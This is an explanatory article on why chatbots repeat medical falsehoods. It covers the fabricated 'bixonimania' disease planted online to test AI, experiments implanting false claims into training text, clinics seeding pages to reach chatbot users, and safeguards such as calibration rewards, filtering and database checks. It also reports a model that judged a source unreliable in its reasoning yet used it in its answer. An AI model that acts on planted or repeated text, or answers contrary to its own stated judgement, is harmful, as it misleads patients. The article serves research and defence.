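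Confabulation may have contributed when users asked about bixonimania by name, since the question implies that the disease exists. ScienceAlert describes a US study in which chatbots readily repeated and elaborated on made-up medical terms in their prompts. But confabulation doesn't explain every answer. The American Council on Science and Health's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT also named the disease when users mentioned only eyelid discolouration and blue light. A model would hardly invent the same name by chance, so the name must have come from the planted text, by one route or the other.

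Getting that diagnosis from symptoms alone took some effort. In Scientific American's podcast interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Thunström recalls that the chatbots first suggested common causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and talked about screens and blue-light glasses.

Thunström designed the hoax to enter Common Crawl, the web collection that probably also carried "vegetative electron microscopy" into language models. But in the same interview, she says that chatbots take in information from the internet in real time and that she immediately noticed them picking up even the blog posts, which fits web search better than training.

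By 2026, newer models could have been trained on the papers about the disease. The American Council on Science and Health reports that ChatGPT called bixonimania probably made-up or pseudoscientific in March 2026, then days later described it as a proposed new subtype of periorbital melanosis, a darkening of the skin around the eyes. Copilot replied that it wasn't a widely recognised diagnosis but still cited articles and case reports as evidence for it. The citations suggest that Copilot was searching the web. ChatGPT's answers may have differed because it searched the web for one and not the other, or because it had been trained on conflicting claims.

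One later answer suggests that ChatGPT had not learned about bixonimania from its training text. In Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking*, Anirban Mahapatra describes asking ChatGPT about the disease a month after *Nature* exposed the hoax. ChatGPT didn't recognise the word and suggested that it might be a typo, slang or a joke. A web search would by then have found news reports about the hoax, so the model probably answered from its training alone, and it showed no sign of having learned that the disease was real. This is only one answer, however, and it may have come from a different model than the earlier answers.

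Straight Arrow News also asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT after the hoax became public. None of them mentioned bixonimania when asked about sore eyes or dark circles, and all three said it wasn't real when asked directly. A chatbot that searches the web could have found the correction in news reports very quickly. The companies may also have changed their models, and according to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, Google said that the earlier answers came from older models. To find out whether the false training text affects answers about symptoms, researchers could switch off web search and question a model whose training text ends after the second paper but before the hoax was exposed.

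### What a retraction can fix

The hoax also fooled some scientists. A peer-reviewed paper in the journal *Cureus* cited one of the fake papers and described bixonimania as an emerging form of periorbital melanosis. ChatGPT's second answer in March 2026 used very similar words, so the *Cureus* paper may have been its source. *Cureus* retracted the paper after *Nature* contacted the journal. The preprint server withdrew the second fake paper on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it.

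A retraction can quickly help a chatbot that searches the web, as long as the chatbot fetches the page with the retraction notice and not another copy of the paper. It doesn't change what a model has already learned from the paper. Later models may also learn the paper's claims if they are trained on web pages collected before the retraction, which include the paper without the notice. Such a model could recall the paper accurately with no indication that anything was wrong with it.

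This makes a chatbot's use of a retracted paper hard to interpret. The chatbot might have learned the paper before the retraction, fetched a copy without the notice, or been given the notice and used the paper anyway. Only the last is clearly a failure to recognise unreliable text. A retracted paper is also not necessarily false. The *Cureus* editors said they no longer had confidence in the accuracy or provenance of the work, but some of what it reported about dark circles could still be right. Counting how often chatbots rely on retracted papers therefore measures which sources they use, and only indirectly how often they are wrong.

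### Links to companies that sell treatments

Web search can also bring commercial claims into an answer. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells can treat autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. Some stem cell research is promising, but many companies sell unproven treatments. The researchers made 540 queries across five cities and got 5,025 links. Of these, 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments and 3.7% to governments and other public institutions.

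The share of links to such businesses was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. Developers probably trained these chatbots on broadly similar web text, so the differences more likely come from how each product finds and selects pages.

Some companies seem to be exploiting this. About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that is unrelated to stem cells and that the researchers hadn't asked about. The researchers believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells only to appear in search results. A web crawler could collect the same pages for training, but the clinics can reach a chatbot's users without that.

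The study counted links, not false statements. Jeremy Snyder, its lead author, says many of the stem cell businesses make unsupported claims about what they can treat. But a chatbot could link to one while warning that the treatment is unproven.

### False claims in clinical notes and social media posts

In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, Mahmud Omar, Vera Sorin and colleagues tested what happens when the false claim is already in the prompt. Mount Sinai, the institution behind the study, describes it in *Can Medical AI Lie?* The researchers gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing made-up medical information. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the prompts used hospital discharge notes, simulated patient cases and social media posts.

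The models accepted false claims more often from discharge notes than from social media, according to Khaleej Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* that for these models, "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written".

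The comparison can't fully establish that, because the claims may have differed as well as the writing. Other people have probably debunked a myth that circulates on social media, and post-training may have taught models to reject it, whereas a recommendation invented for a discharge note is new to everyone. The researchers also tested wording more directly by presenting claims with various kinds of faulty reasoning. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that most of these made the models less likely to accept the claim, perhaps because they resemble the way people argue for quack remedies. Appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments made the models more likely to accept it. Larger models tended to resist false claims better, with exceptions.

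All of these errors can be explained without false training text. Training may still matter indirectly, if models have learned that hospital notes are usually right. Li and colleagues found a similar preference for newspapers over novels. Such a preference would be sensible in most cases, but it would also make a chatbot more likely to accept a fake paper it finds through web search, since the text of a fetched page enters the prompt just as a pasted note does.

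A model may recognise that a recommendation is false and still pass it on. When the small model in Sutradhar and Roger's experiments went along with a false claim in its prompt, words for falsehood still appeared in its middle layers. The task also matters, because putting a discharge note into plain English mostly means repeating what it says. A model might do that faithfully while containing a signal that the advice is wrong.

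### Medical myths about race

The false belief that Black and white people have inherently different lungs was in textbooks and clinical practice long before chatbots existed. In a 2023 study of race-based medicine, Omiye and colleagues asked four chatbots the same nine questions, five times each. Every chatbot gave at least one answer that repeated race-based medicine.

These errors probably came from training text, because a model making up answers would be unlikely to arrive at the same misconceptions that doctors have held for generations. The myths had been in print for so long that any large text collection would include them, so web search isn't needed to explain the errors. Some were once official practice. Until 2021, the standard US formulas for estimating kidney function included an adjustment for race, so a model could have learned it from reputable guidelines that later changed.

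The wording of a question may still have affected the answers. Asking how to calculate lung capacity for a Black patient implies that race should affect the calculation, and a chatbot might answer on that assumption even if it would reject the idea when asked directly. Comparing answers to the two wordings would help to distinguish a learned falsehood from a tendency to accept the user's premise.

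The chatbots sometimes gave different answers when Omiye and colleagues repeated a question. Changing answers about someone's birthday suggest that the model doesn't know the date, but here they may mean that it has learned both the myth and its refutation and writes one or the other by chance.

Every chatbot repeated at least one myth, but that does not show the myths were common in their answers. Each chatbot gave 45 answers. If it had an independent 5% chance of repeating a myth in each one, it would still have a 90% chance of doing so at least once. The models are also three years old, and developers have since had a published list of myths to train against. Good answers to the same nine questions today might show only that developers fixed the answers to those nine. A better retest would ask an open model such as OLMo about less well-known myths and search its training text for each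 one, as *Diagnosing our datasets* did for other debunked health claims.

### What people do with the answers

Even a model that gives correct answers may not help the person using it. In a February 2026 *Nature Medicine* study described by ScienceAlert, chatbots on their own got the right medical answer almost 95% of the time. People who used the same chatbots got it less than 35% of the time, no more often than people who didn't use them.

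False training text can't explain most of that gap, because the models were the same in both cases. People may leave out details that matter. In the study of 21 models, the models failed to suggest the right set of possible conditions more than 80% of the time at the first stage of diagnosis, when they had only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms. With examination findings and lab results, their accuracy rose above 90%. A chatbot might also mention the right condition among several others and leave the user to choose.

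For the same reason, the 35% doesn't measure how well people can distinguish a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Someone who never saw the right answer could not have recognised it. To measure that ability, researchers would have to show people both right and wrong answers and ask which ones they trusted.

The answers themselves do little to help users spot errors, because most have the same confident tone. Users can ask a model how confident it is in a medical answer, but its reply is an imperfect guide. Snyder says that the chatbots in his study presented information as "a sort of ground truth" with a small link to a source that seemed reputable. A list of references also makes an answer look reliable, even if some of the papers don't exist.

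In The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, Tim Lash of the West Health Policy Center, a US non-profit, describes a survey whose respondents divided about evenly into users who trusted AI, users who distrusted it, and people who couldn't decide. General distrust doesn't protect anyone from a particular false answer, and someone who doubts everything a chatbot writes will also doubt its correct advice to go to hospital.

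Many users don't check with a doctor. *L'intelligenza artificiale si inventa una malattia*, on Beppe Grillo's blog, cites a March 2026 poll by KFF, a US health research organisation. Among adults who had asked a chatbot about their physical health, 42% did not then see a doctor, nor did 58% of those who had asked about their mental health. Some of them presumably had minor problems and did not need to see one.

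### Documented and potential harm

Most of the evidence concerns potential harm. The *BMJ Open* audit rated answers by what might happen to a user who followed them, but nobody in the study did. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, describes chatbots that recommended water for infants and left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarises what appears to be the same study and reports that unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. An omission can be as dangerous as a false statement, but false training text is unlikely to cause omissions.

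*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026. That judgement about risk is reasonable given the number of users. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If answers seriously harmed one in a million of them, there would be about 230 cases a week, and most would probably never appear in a medical journal.

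Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* describes a man who was hospitalised with psychosis after consulting ChatGPT about cutting out table salt. The bixonimania hoax is documented to have affected the scientific literature, but accounts of it describe no patient who came to harm. To link an injury to false training text, investigators would need the conversation, including what the user told the chatbot. They would also need to know whether the chatbot had searched the web, and to find the false claim in the model's training text. Doctors who treat a patient afterwards will seldom have any of this information.

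## What reduces confident repetition of learned falsehoods?

Making a model abstain when its confidence is low does little to stop it repeating a learned falsehood, because its confidence in the falsehood is often high. Developers can instead keep false text out of training, correct the model afterwards, or check its answers against an outside source. These methods can work even when the model's confidence is high, but each needs a way to tell true from false, such as a filter, an answer key or a database.

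### Penalising wrong answers

Most tests reward guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, *t*, to the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

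$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's chance of being right, *p*, is greater than the target, *t*. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%.) On average, a model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 90% it gains 0.6.

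Some exams for people have also subtracted points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the main AI tests to do the same and to state the penalty. Stating it lets one model adjust to both high and low penalties, whereas a hidden penalty favours cautious models when it is high and models that guess more when it is low. Testers can then ask the same questions under several stated penalties and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

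Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to the false claim, from Slocum and colleagues' experiments, that cakes bake at 450°F. With a target of 75%, its expected score for answering is 0.6 points, so it answers and loses 3. A target of 95% would make it abstain, but it would also withhold every true answer to which it assigns 90% confidence. Training on these scores could lower the model's confidence in 450°F, but only if the questions include one about baking temperatures with a correct answer key.

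### Training models to state honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to report how likely its answers were to be right. The model reasons about a question, answers it, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\text{reward} = c - (q - c)^2$$

The reward for an answer given with 90% confidence is 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states its confidence as *p*, and that reward is *p*². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

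The squared penalty matters because some other penalties would reward deliberate mistakes. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right would expect to lose about 0.19 points even if it stated 50% confidence. It could avoid that loss by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from about two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other collections covering trivia, maths, science and common sense:

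| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA (%) | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other questions (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for calibration too | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and improved both calibration and discrimination. A separate classifier trained to judge the answers did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07, but its calibration error on the other questions was 0.24, and it required running a second large model.

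These results don't show that the method works on learned falsehoods. A model can detect that it lacks evidence when a paragraph is missing, but there is no such sign when it has learned a falsehood. None of the test collections focused on popular misconceptions.

This kind of training may not lower a model's confidence in a thoroughly learned falsehood, even when the training questions include it. Wang and colleagues point out that the model learns only from confidence levels it happens to state during training. The usual procedure samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If every response gives the same falsehood at 95% confidence, every reward is about −0.90, so no response beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question. If one response states 80% instead, it earns a higher reward of −0.64, and training can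 start to lower the model's confidence.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* proves that a model gets the highest reward by stating its confidence honestly, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that this incentive doesn't guarantee calibration, which can still get worse when training is imperfect or when users ask different kinds of questions from those in training. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. That might expose a falsehood that conflicts with one of the reasoning steps, but it is less likely to help when the model recalls the claim without reasoning.

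### Changing what the model learns

Filtering acts on the falsehood itself. In Alber and colleagues' vaccine experiment, a perfect filter would have prevented the whole rise in harmful answers.

Real filters miss some false text and remove some accurate text. Suppose 2,000 false documents and 500 accurate ones discuss a rare disease. A filter that removes 90% of the false documents reduces their share of the topic from 80% to 29%. If it also removes half of the accurate documents, the false share falls only to 44%. Filters are especially likely to remove pages that debunk a claim, such as those debunking "vegetative electron microscopy". A filter that favours reputable sources would also keep the old textbooks that contain the myth about race and lungs.

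Developers could also keep doubtful text but tell the model where it came from. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) note that models usually learn from documents without source information, so they must distinguish sources mainly by style. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest including details such as the web address during pretraining, though the existing models trained this way are small proofs of concept.

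Slocum and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that labelling training documents would help, since their models learned most false claims even from documents labelled as false. But each model saw those labels only in further training about a single claim. A model that saw the source of every document throughout pretraining might learn which sources to rely on, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model did to a small extent.

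Developers who know about a falsehood can try to correct it in post-training. One method Kalai and colleagues list is direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. To correct the cake model, a rater would have to prefer "350°F" to "450°F". A rater who also believed 450°F was right would reinforce the error instead.

Corrections may also have side effects. Gekhman and colleagues, cited by Kalai and colleagues, found that further training on new information could reduce hallucinations at first and increase them later. Corrections could also require too much text. If replacing a falsehood with the truth took 2,000 documents, about the minimum that Slocum and colleagues typically needed to implant a falsehood, correcting 1,000 falsehoods would take two million.

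### Checking answers against a medical database

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes chain-of-verification, a method in which a model drafts an answer and rechecks each factual claim in it before replying. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on questions that ask for a list. The share of listed items that were correct rose from 17% to 36%, and the average number of false items fell from 2.95 to 0.68. The method should work better on confabulations than on learned falsehoods, which the model may confirm when it rechecks them.

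Alber and colleagues' safeguard avoids this problem by checking a model's claims against a knowledge graph, a database that links medical concepts through relationships such as "metoprolol treats high blood pressure". If a model writes that metoprolol treats asthma, the system can flag the claim because the database doesn't support it, regardless of how confident the model is.

The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, a figure known as recall. Its F1 score was 85.7%. This score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged passages that really are harmful:

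$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a precision of 81.3%, but that would make the F1 score 86.3%, which is higher than the paper reports. The reported recall and F1 score imply a precision of about 80.3%, so roughly one in five flagged passages was harmless.

False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where harmful answers should be rarer. If half of the test passages were harmful, the screen wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only 20 of a chatbot's next 1,000 answers were harmful, the screen would catch about 18 of them but also flag about 220 harmless answers. A hospital would have to pay someone to review the flagged answers or accept that the chatbot often withholds harmless ones.

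The screen might also flag a new treatment as an error because its database doesn't yet include it, and it could miss a mistake in the medical literature that has found its way into both the database and the model. Because it checks only what an answer claims, it will also miss omissions, such as the lack of a warning to go to hospital.

### Retrieval and the choice of sources

A correct page found through retrieval can override a learned falsehood or supply a fact missing from the training text. But the answer then depends on which pages the search finds and which of them the model follows.

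Ahdritz and Kleiman tested whether models can ignore bad sources. They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, online forums, fan fiction and conspiratorial rants. They labelled each document with a supposed web address. Because the subjects were fictional, a model could find answers to questions about them only in the documents.

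In one task, a model received a single untrustworthy document that answered the question, along with 15 irrelevant ones. The instructions told it to ignore untrustworthy sources and to abstain if it wasn't confident. In another task, it also received a reliable document with a slightly different answer. The table shows the range across the different sources:

| Model | Repeated the only source, an unreliable one (%) | Failed to give the reliable source's answer (%) |
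|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91–96 | 18–46 |
| GPT-4o | 99–100 | 10–34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71 | 3–29 |
| o4-mini | 96–100 | 1–7 |
| o3 | 99–100 | 1–28 |

The models were much better at choosing between two sources than at rejecting a bad source when they had no other to compare it with. Bixonimania in 2024 was roughly the second case, since a search could find the hoax but no correction. The test used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

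Ahdritz and Kleiman also found that all the models could name the better source when asked, so their failures don't come only from an inability to recognise unreliable text. In one summary task, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction isn't a factual source, but its summary still included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction. Reasoning models generally did better than others, apparently because they wrote down their judgement of each source before answering, but their answers didn't always follow it.

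In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models choose between sources that disagree. They gave each model two tables with conflicting facts about a fictional person, place or organisation, such as different dates of birth, and attributed each table to a made-up source. The models tended to favour government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both agencies and newspapers to both individuals and social media users.

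Repetition reversed this preference. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and the government's table once, every model favoured the social media user. The repetition shifted the models' preferences by an average of 30 percentage points, even though it added no new source. When two social media users shared a single table, the shift was only about 6 points and the models still favoured the government. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed.

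This is a serious weakness for web search, because a false claim is easy to copy onto many pages. It also means that a popular misconception can have an advantage in both pretraining and the search results. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier research in which models tended to rely on retrieved text that agreed with what they had learned. If a search finds one page that repeats a learned falsehood and another that corrects it, the model may rely on the page that repeats it.

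Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to give the same answer probabilities when text was repeated as the original model gave when it wasn't. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. In the same comparison, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government sources over unattributed text. They tested this on only one model and with short tables, so it may work less well on ordinary web pages.

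Another approach is to tell the model where its sources disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split an answer into separate claims and compare each claim with every retrieved document. If some documents support a claim and others contradict it, the system reports the conflict and asks the model to answer again. They tested this on a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question, giving each model ten documents from Google Search. The table shows accuracy in percentages:

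| Model | Retrieval only | Told to weigh the evidence | Told about conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9 | 86.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.2 |

Even with ten documents, the models got 15% to 19% of the questions wrong. The experiment doesn't show how much retrieval itself helped, because it didn't include the same models without search. Reporting the conflicts raised accuracy by 1.0 to 4.1 points. When a conflict was detected, reporting it corrected 37% to 74% of the wrong answers and made 1.6% to 3.9% of the right ones wrong.

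One of the spoiled answers shows how retrieval can introduce a misconception. A model had correctly answered that chewing gum is not illegal in Singapore, although the law bans importing and selling it. The model reversed its answer after comparing it with the retrieved documents, because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing gum was illegal.

ConflictScore treats all documents as equal, which could encourage false balance. If nine medical pages say that vaccines don't cause autism and one conspiracy site says that they do, the system would report a conflict. Having gpt-oss-20b first assess how trustworthy each document was raised its accuracy only from 85.03% to 85.19%. The checking also takes time because the system compares every claim with every document. One run of 2,293 items took about six hours.

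Asking models for balance takes fewer resources but achieved little in the same study. Three models wrote reports from documents that contradicted each other. In GPT-5.4 Mini's reports, 51.3% of the claims were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Detailed instructions to hedge and point out disagreements lowered this only to 50.2%, and for Qwen3-32B they raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%. The scoring may be part of the reason, because a report that accurately describes each side in a separate sentence can still count as making conflicting claims.

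### What hospitals and developers can do

Hospitals can't usually change a commercial model's training, but they can control how staff use it. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, propose that a hospital first define the task, the users and any prohibited uses. The hospital would then test the system on local cases, including unusual ones, and release it gradually with set conditions for stopping. The proposal comes from doctors and researchers and has no official force.

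They also want hospitals to repeat the tests after any change to the model, its instructions or the documents it retrieves. An update could remove a known falsehood or introduce a new one. For uses such as diagnosis and treatment advice, they recommend first running the system silently, so that nobody acts on its answers, and then conducting prospective studies.

General testing is unlikely to find a rare learned falsehood. If a false claim affects one question in 10,000, a test of 500 random cases has only about a 5% chance of including such a question. A more useful approach is for developers and health systems to test specifically for planted misinformation and compare answers with biomedical databases, as Patil and colleagues recommend. They also recommend checking that retrieved sources are current and support the claims that cite them.

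Official guidance includes similar but more general safeguards. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the World Health Organization recommends testing systems on representative data before use, giving people clear responsibility for oversight, and monitoring the systems afterwards so that developers can update or withdraw them. FUTURE-AI, a set of 30 recommendations by more than 100 experts, includes documenting training data. This would help investigators trace a false answer to its source, which they can rarely do today.

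The US Food and Drug Administration finalised guidance in 2025 that lets manufacturers of AI medical devices specify future changes and how they will test them. Patil and colleagues note that the guidance doesn't yet fully address generative systems. Much medical software can also avoid device regulation by letting clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, so hospitals often have to oversee it.

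Human review catches a falsehood only if the reviewer knows it is false. A doctor who learned the same myth about race and lungs would approve a chatbot's answer that repeats it. Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Patil and colleagues cite a study of experienced endoscopists who routinely used AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When they later worked without it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4%.

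The hospitals with the fewest specialists are often also the least able to pay for testing and monitoring. None of these safeguards covers people who ask a consumer chatbot at home. For them, Patil and colleagues suggest that doctors ask patients what a chatbot has told them and correct any misunderstandings, but this can only help patients who see a doctor.
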